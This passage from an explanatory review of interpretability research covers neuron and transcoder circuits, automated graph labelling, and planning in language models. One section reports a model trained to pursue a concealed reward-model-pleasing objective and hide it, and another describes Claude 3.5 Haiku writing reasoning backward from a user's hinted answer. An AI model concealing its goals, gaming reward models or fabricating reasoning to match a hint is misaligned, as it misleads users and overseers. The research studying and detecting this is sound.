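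Transcoder features have the same problem with errors, and the transcoder can be far bigger than the model it explains. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all. If each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one, the transcoder has about 3.4 billion parameters, roughly 27 times as many as the model.

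### Going back to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether all this training is necessary. They compared neurons with autoencoder features on a subject-verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" (which needs "are") and "The parent" (which needs "is"). The measure $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

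To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average activation and run the rest of the model normally. They then do the reverse, setting the circuit's own nodes to their averages. This gives two scores:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, $\bar{C}$ is the model with everything except the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all nodes at their averages. Each $m$ is an average over the test examples. Suppose the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, 3.6 in the circuit alone, 0.2 in the model without the circuit, and 0 in the fully averaged model. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness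 of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is a different measure from the completeness score of an attribution graph, for which higher is better.

Neurons did well once Arora and colleagues made two changes. Earlier comparisons had measured "neurons" at the output of the MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed them together. Arora and colleagues measured them before this mixing, when each neuron still has its own value, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of ranking nodes, which averages gradients over several backward passes, with RelP. RelP freezes the model's nonlinear parts, much as a local replacement model does, and takes a single backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly perfectly on both measures, matching the autoencoder features.

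The set of connections between the neurons was less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A person could look through 200 neurons in an afternoon, but 100,000 edges would take far longer.

The benchmark counts nodes but doesn't measure whether people can understand them. To examine that, Arora and colleagues traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. They kept the 257 neurons that passed an attribution threshold, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example,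 when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that some neurons make usable nodes, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the team chose the 23 for being readable, and the other 234 also had high attribution scores.

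### Does a neuron have one main meaning?

A neuron that responds to five unrelated concepts can still belong to a small circuit for verbs if the test sentences involve only one of those concepts. The benchmark therefore can't settle the older argument about whether neurons are readable.

The case for learned features starts from superposition. If large models rely on it, a graph of neurons will always contain nodes that mix several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed learning a larger set of features from the activations, building models without superposition, or combining the two approaches. But superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, though the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition and polysemanticity as the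 same thing.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had co-written *Zoom In*, argued for a different explanation in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of it. Cammarata holds that most neurons track one central concept and acquire related offshoots during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reinterprets the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V shapes. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

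His main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because each may have its own meaning. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He has since returned to that model, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

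With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the jump, but the standard for success might. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, even if its main role is clear. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* notes that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, with a technical paper still to come.

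Nanda's first objection matters most for drawing graphs, because a node's label has to explain why the node is active on the given prompt. If the prompt is "do it yourself", the label "iy" is useless, even if training led naturally from one to the other. Cammarata's percentages would be much stronger evidence for using neurons as nodes if independent readers could use his one-concept labels alone to predict when the neurons activate.

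### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of searching for better units in an existing one. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes a concept less likely to be spread over many neurons. The nodes of these circuits are neurons and other single channels, and the edges are the model's own nonzero weights.

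The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

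One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes two numbers from the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

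Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original task supports a circuit more strongly than a good faithfulness score on the sentences used to find it.

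The circuits look less tidy when we count all the connections their parts have. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The team also chose its three worked examples because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This gives some reason to think that the approach extends beyond selected circuits.

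Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they edited the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the edit across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

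The figures below give a sense of scale, but they can't be used to rank the units because they come from different models and tasks, and the performance scores measure different things.

| Unit | Reported circuit | Performance kept | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | Thousands of nodes in sparse feature circuits | Similar to neurons at equal size, in the test by Arora and colleagues | An autoencoder for each place in the model |
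| Cross-layer transcoder features | 55 nodes for an acronym | Completeness score of 0.70 | A transcoder for the whole model |
| MLP neurons | About 200 for verb agreement | Faithfulness close to 1 | None |
| Channels of a weight-sparse model | 12 nodes and 9 edges for closing a string | Nearly perfect on the task | A new model, at 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

### How a person names the nodes

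Whatever the units are, someone has to decide what they mean. A researcher usually labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the output tokens it most strongly promotes or suppresses. If the passages all mention Texan cities, the label might be "Texas". If the passages have little in common but the feature strongly promotes the token "Austin", the label might be "say Austin". The researcher then groups the labelled features into supernodes.

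*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Speed is one reason to automate annotation, and another is that different people may group the same features differently.

### ADAG: clustering by role in the computation

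Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated every step from tracing to labelling. They argue that the usual evidence is too local, because it covers only the token where a feature is active and what the feature would promote there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. For a neuron with activation $a$, they are

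$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = a \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $y_j$ is the logit of candidate output $j$. The first list shows which input tokens caused the neuron to activate, and the second shows which outputs it raised or lowered. The derivatives come from the same frozen version of the model that the team uses for tracing.

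To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $p$ of their input lists and the cosine similarity $q$ of their output lists, counting negative values as zero. It then takes their harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$, which is low if either number is low. Two neurons with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $q$ is zero, so their combined similarity is zero. ADAG averages these similarities over prompts and uses a clustering algorithm to group the neurons. The researcher still chooses the number of groups.

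On the state-capital questions, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had fully opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. However, the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which measures how distinct clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19.

For the labels, one language model writes candidate descriptions of a cluster. A second model sees only the description and the text and predicts the cluster's scores. The correlation between predicted and true scores is the description's grade. Arora and colleagues compared the results with an expert's descriptions of eight supernodes that people had put together by hand:

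| Description of | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the supernode | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the supernode does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The advantage in the second row is probably smaller than it looks, because the language model had 20 attempts per supernode and the pipeline kept the best one. For output effects, the same model also wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them, which may favour wording that suits it.

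Interventions give a more independent check. The model normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. When the team set the cluster "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas" at 93.4%. Setting "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect on their own. The team also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes elicits harmful medical advice, and found clusters that made such advice more or less frequent.

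### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, writes a description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. A graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

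They tested the pipeline on 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. The graphs are for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In one test, a language model is given a supernode's description and has to pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of that supernode. In the other, it has to pick the five of ten text samples that activate the supernode.

| Grouping | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
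|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The pipeline's lead in the first test is partly circular, because the pipeline groups features by their written descriptions and the test measures whether those descriptions fit together. A person might have merged two features because of their positions in the graph, and the test doesn't count that reason. In the second test, which uses actual text, people and the pipeline are practically equal.

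Patel and colleagues then ran 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the middle step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two cases, and in the remaining case the pruned graph contained no relevant features. GPT-5 mini's input also includes the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have inferred the middle step from those alone. But the supernodes did affect the model's answers. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

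In arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier researchers had already found. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and token position, as well as all the edges of the graph, all of which people use. Patel and colleagues tested only one annotating model and one set of transcoders.

Labels that take little effort to produce make it possible to find interesting graphs that nobody thought to look for. The team annotated 1,000 graphs of snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4, a larger model, rate how interesting they were. They looked at ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. In the other, groups for several Academy Award categories were active at once before the model named one. Since nobody read the other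 990 graphs, we don't know how many interesting ones the rating missed. The team also pruned the graphs heavily, keeping only the nodes that account for 40% of the influence instead of the usual 80%.

### Probe prompting

Patel and colleagues credit Birardi and Paulo with a third approach, which tests features on new prompts before naming them. A language model lists the concepts in the original prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and the researcher checks the list. The pipeline then puts each concept into a short template sentence, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records where each feature is most active. A feature that consistently peaks on "Dallas" across these sentences gets that name. A feature that usually peaks on a word like "is", just before "Austin", is named "say Austin" if it is in layer 7 or later. Features whose activity spreads over a phrase become relation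 nodes.

Probe prompts can correct a label based on stray examples. One feature in the Dallas graph had an existing automatic label of "AssemblyCulture", but the probe prompts pointed to Texas. Over five prompts, the named subgraphs averaged 0.54 for replacement score and 0.83 for completeness score, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. These scores depend almost entirely on which nodes the subgraph keeps, so they measure how much of the graph the names cover, not whether the names are right.

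A better test is to swap the entities in a prompt and see which features remain. About 64% of features carried over between prompts with the same structure. The share was 80–92% in early layers but 0–50% in late layers, so a label for a late feature may apply to little beyond the original prompt. The method failed on a French prompt until its developer added French probe sentences. The initial evaluation included no interventions, and its thresholds came from short factual prompts on one small model.

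## Do attribution graphs show language models planning ahead or pursuing hidden goals?

A language model outputs one token at a time and is trained mostly to predict the next one, so it could in principle write a rhyming poem without representing any word beyond the next. Researchers had already reported planning in networks that play games. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming poems. In one couplet, they found that the model represented the last word of a line before writing the line's first word.

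### The couplet that ends in "rabbit"

The team prompted Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected Haiku to improvise the ending. In that case, nothing in the model would represent "rabbit" until the last moment, when features for the rhyme and for the subject matter would together promote it.

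The researchers traced the graph back from the output "rabbit", and it suggested that the model had chosen the word earlier. An important group of features was active on the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then had positive edges to "say 'rabbit'" features at the end of the second line. To find where the choice took effect, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

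So far this is forward planning, in which the representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the earlier words that prepare for it. To look for backward planning, the team drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features appear there too, and they promote features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which set up a comparison with an animal. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

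They also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which loses the rhyme but makes sense. Other results were clumsier, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One published line written with "rabbit" injected ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

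The 70% measures how often the model follows a planned word that researchers inserted, not how often it plans by itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model improvised.

### A calculation that starts from the answer

In another case, Haiku has to solve a problem that includes cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. The user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku writes a solution that states a value for the cosine, multiplies it by 5 and arrives at 4.

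The graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's hint. It got 0.8 from the hinted 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, through a feature that represents 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When they repeated the test with a problem containing √0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct result regardless of the hint.

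This is a clear example of working backwards from a goal, although the goal came from the prompt. The experiment with changed hints is enough to show that the answer depends on the hint, and it needs no access to activations. The graph also shows the hidden division, but it doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The team also had a good idea of what they would find, so the case is little evidence of how well the method would work in an audit without such a lead.

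### A model trained to conceal its objective

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also became more likely to satisfy biases it had only read about. This suggests a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models, since separate habits would not have spread to biases the model was never rewarded for satisfying.

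The team trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only where the text discussed the study or its biases, but in conversations between a human and an assistant, it was active regardless of the topic. It was active on all 100 short prompts in that format, but on only one when the team removed the format. The transcoder's training data contained no conversations, so it can't have learned this association from them.

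The team then suppressed this feature and several related ones while the model was answering:

| Question to the model | Biased behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem itself | About 48% | About 12% |
| What are some top law schools? | Advises calling 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| What are some top law schools? | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
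| What is the best ingredient for soup? | "Chocolate" | Chosen answer | "Vegetables" instead |

The table simplifies the chocolate graph, in which most of the support for "chocolate" bypasses the features for reward-model biases. Features for herbs, for example, promote the word directly. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on this bias directly. The model therefore has an ordinary tendency to recommend chocolate, as well as a weaker route through its hidden objective.

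These graphs show that a concealed objective can have an identifiable effect on a model's answers, but they don't show planning like that in the rabbit couplet. The bias features act like a constant influence on every reply, which takes effect when the topic offers an opportunity, and the published accounts don't describe the model working backward from a future outcome. The researchers also already knew the objective and which features to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss such a mechanism in another model, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence of safety.

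### Why decoding a future word is not enough

The rabbit couplet is a striking example, but it leaves open what else should count as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen propose a definition. Latent planning is planning that the model doesn't write out. Given an input of $n$ tokens, a model plans for a token or concept $t$ if it has an internal representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

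- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits.

Requiring $k$ to be greater than 1 excludes ordinary next-token prediction. The second condition excludes cases in which the words in between would have been the same anyway. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" two tokens later. But the model could have predicted the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

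Both conditions are about causes, but most earlier research on planning in language models looked only at what a probe or similar tool could decode. In 2023 Pal and colleagues decoded a model's upcoming tokens from a single activation vector, without calling this planning. Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from the activations of models about to start writing it. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a model's story from its activations on the prompt. These studies showed that activations contain information about later text, but not that the model uses it.

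Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of Dong and colleagues' experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. They used a probe to predict which of four common animals the model would choose, based on activations from the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B, a model that Dong and colleagues had also used. It scored close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

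To test whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the last token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. The choice of animal may have depended on earlier parts of the prompt, which the patch did not change. In any case, the sentences show little sign of preparation. One continuation describes "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

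Definitions of planning differ. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines it through features from sparse autoencoders. Its requirements include that the feature's output direction promotes the future token and that the feature influences what comes before that token, including the next word. This is also a causal definition, but it ties the plan to a single feature that directly promotes the planned word. It could miss a plan spread over several features, each for part of a word's sound.

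### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen first looked for planning one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should end with "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model hasn't yet produced. Their dataset contains 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the team filtered them by hand and rewrote some. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with one completed example so that the model would continue with an article.

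All the models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that call for it (a recall above 0.8), but they differed on "an". A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model has to continue with "is 1".

| Qwen-3 model | Choosing "an" | Choosing "is" | Planning features when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Fails | Seldom active |
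| 4B | Partial success | Slightly below chance | Far fewer in failures than in successes |
| 8B | Better than 4B | Perfect | Far fewer in failures than in successes |
| 14B | Recall above 0.8 | Perfect | Many in both |

The small models' failures don't come from a lack of knowledge. They could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog". They also named the intended noun fairly often when the prompt already included the correct article.

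In the attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" feed a group of features that promote "an". To test such features across the dataset, the team automatically selected those that are active on the last token of the prompt and that either promote the planned word or have it in at least five of the ten texts that activate them most. When the team set these planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, its probability of choosing "an" fell. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed raised the probability sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that call for "a", and multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help.

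The asymmetry makes sense if the models write "a" by default and use information about the noun mainly to override that default. In that case, even a correct "a" is poor evidence of planning.

Most of the planning features' influence on the choice between "a" and "an" must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". A simpler explanation would be that the output vector of the "accountant" feature happens to point towards "an" and promotes it directly, which could decide the choice if some other mechanism promoted both articles. To test this, the team repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks every indirect effect. Setting the planning features to zero then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. A further experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team activated the planning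 features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

One objection is that this isn't planning, because the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word and output its first piece, as it would for any word made of several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models show the same behaviour with "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible unit. This weakens the objection, but in both tasks the planned word directly follows the word it influences. The same is true of their small test in Chinese, which requires a particular measure word before each noun (as in "two head of cattle"). Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. In Spanish, where the noun determines the choice between "el" and "la", the models had few planning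 features and the interventions had little effect. These experiments therefore show, at most, that the models plan one word ahead, and only in some constructions.

### The same test on 985 couplets

Hanna and Ameisen returned to poetry to look for planning over a whole line. They used Qwen-3 32B to write 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each smaller model add a second line. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as rhymes.

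The graphs for the larger models differ from the rabbit graph. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", with little sign of planning at the start of the line. Halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active, and the model carried the sound features forward until it produced "laid". When the team amplified the end-approaching features early in a line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too early, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

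The team next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they reversed and strengthened the original rhyme features (multiplying them by −3) and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonable given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without interference. This result supports the idea that they plan ahead.

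Backward planning would also require the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. The steering did change the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling would. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the team removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. Without steering, it completed even the steered line with the old rhyme almost 60% of the time. The team concluded that the models show no strong backward planning in couplets.

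A few of the couplet graphs looked more promising because a feature for a specific word was active shortly before the model wrote it, for example a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". The team collected such features and activated them in neutral prose from children's stories. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat "and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature active, she saw a cat "in the night". Another feature led to the phrase "recurring dream". Larger models adapted the surrounding words more often, but even for the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent and included both the target word and wording adapted to it. These features also occur in only a small minority of couplets.

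### Why did Claude and Qwen-3 give different results?

The obvious explanation is scale. Both of Hanna and Ameisen's kinds of planning improve with size in Qwen-3, with forward planning ahead of backward planning, and Haiku may be further along. They suggest that backward planning is hard for a model to learn and brings little benefit in ordinary training. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from whatever it wrote.

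A third study makes it hard to leave the matter there. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and found evidence of backward planning in all of them. They used no transcoders. Instead, they averaged a model's activations over many lines with the same rhyme and took the difference between two such averages. To switch from "-ing" to "-ight", for instance, they added the vector

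$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

to the residual stream at a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original one does without steering. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

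To test for backward planning, the researchers have the model write a second line, with or without steering. They then delete the first line and the last word of the second, and ask the model to complete what remains. Since the prompt no longer contains the rhyme, the model can recover it only from the wording of the second line. All 23 models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original.

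| | Lindsey and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 23 open models, 1B to 32B |
| What they changed | Transcoder features for words and rhymes | Transcoder features for sounds | Average difference between two rhymes |
| Test of preparation | Resample the line after changing the plan | Complete the line with the first line present | Complete the line with the first line removed |
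| Backward planning in couplets | Yes, in selected examples | Little | Yes, weaker in small models |

The difference between the two completion tests probably accounts for much of the disagreement about Qwen-3. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the model always has another source for the rhyme. Steering supplies the new rhyme while it is applied, and the first line supplies the old rhyme once steering stops. Either would make a slight preparation in the wording difficult to detect. Maar and colleagues' version is more sensitive, but it may also pick up something other than planning. Lines that rhyme with "light" often end in "night" or "bright", so the steering vector may carry some of the meaning of these words along with their sound. A model steered towards the subject of light will write lines that naturally end in "-ight", whether or not it is preparing a rhyme.

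The transcoders are another possible cause. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, while the cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million in total. In Qwen-3, a rhyme such as "-ayed" appears as separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the rule for finding these features misses a fair number of them. Intervening on only some of a rhyme's features would have a weaker effect than intervening on all of them. The replication report by Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations describes something similar in other small models. To rhyme with "bent", these models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" alongside an "-ent" feature. The report leaves open whether the models work this way or the transcoders have split a single representation.

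The location of the plan also varies between models, and size alone doesn't predict it. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. Steering at the newline, where Haiku's plan appeared, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and not in the larger Qwen-3 32B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that the newline had a causal role only in Gemma 3 27B, where the influence moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30.

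Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B carries out its plan through a mechanism that partly resembles the one in Qwen-3. Two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line. Copying the steered activations of these two heads into an unsteered run reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near its end. A model that works this way would choose its last few words to lead up to the rhyme without having planned the whole line. That would fit both Maar and colleagues' positive result and the Qwen-3 graphs, in which the rhyme appears late.

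Part of the contrast also comes from how the researchers chose their examples. The Haiku paper concentrates on cases in which the method found something, while the Qwen-3 results are averages over hundreds of couplets. Qwen-3 14B would have looked like a better planner if its paper had covered only the "in the night" couplets. Haiku might look worse if its results were averaged over many ordinary couplets, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

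Backward planning over a short stretch of text is well supported in several models, but the evidence for planning an entire line comes mainly from Haiku. The evidence about goals is narrower still, because Hanna and Ameisen couldn't look for the hinted-answer mechanism in Qwen-3, as models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks of that kind. Hidden goals pose a further problem because attribution graphs normally start from one output token, and there may be no single word that reveals the goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing what causes it. They note that few researchers have tried this.

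## What plans can be read out of agents trained to play games?

Claims about planning are easier to check in a board game than in a rhyming couplet. The rules fix what each move does, and a researcher can decode a plan from the agent's activations, then watch whether the agent follows it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The researchers decoded arrows on the board's squares that join up into routes for the boxes. When they edited the arrows, the agent usually took a different route.

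The agent learned through reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights so that its actions earn more reward. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting how the world responds to an action. MuZero, a game-playing program, has such a component and runs a hand-written search procedure on it. If a model-free agent plans, it must have learned both to predict and to search during training.

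### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves one square at a time on an 8 × 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by stepping into the box's square. It can't pull boxes or push two at once, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 for every step.

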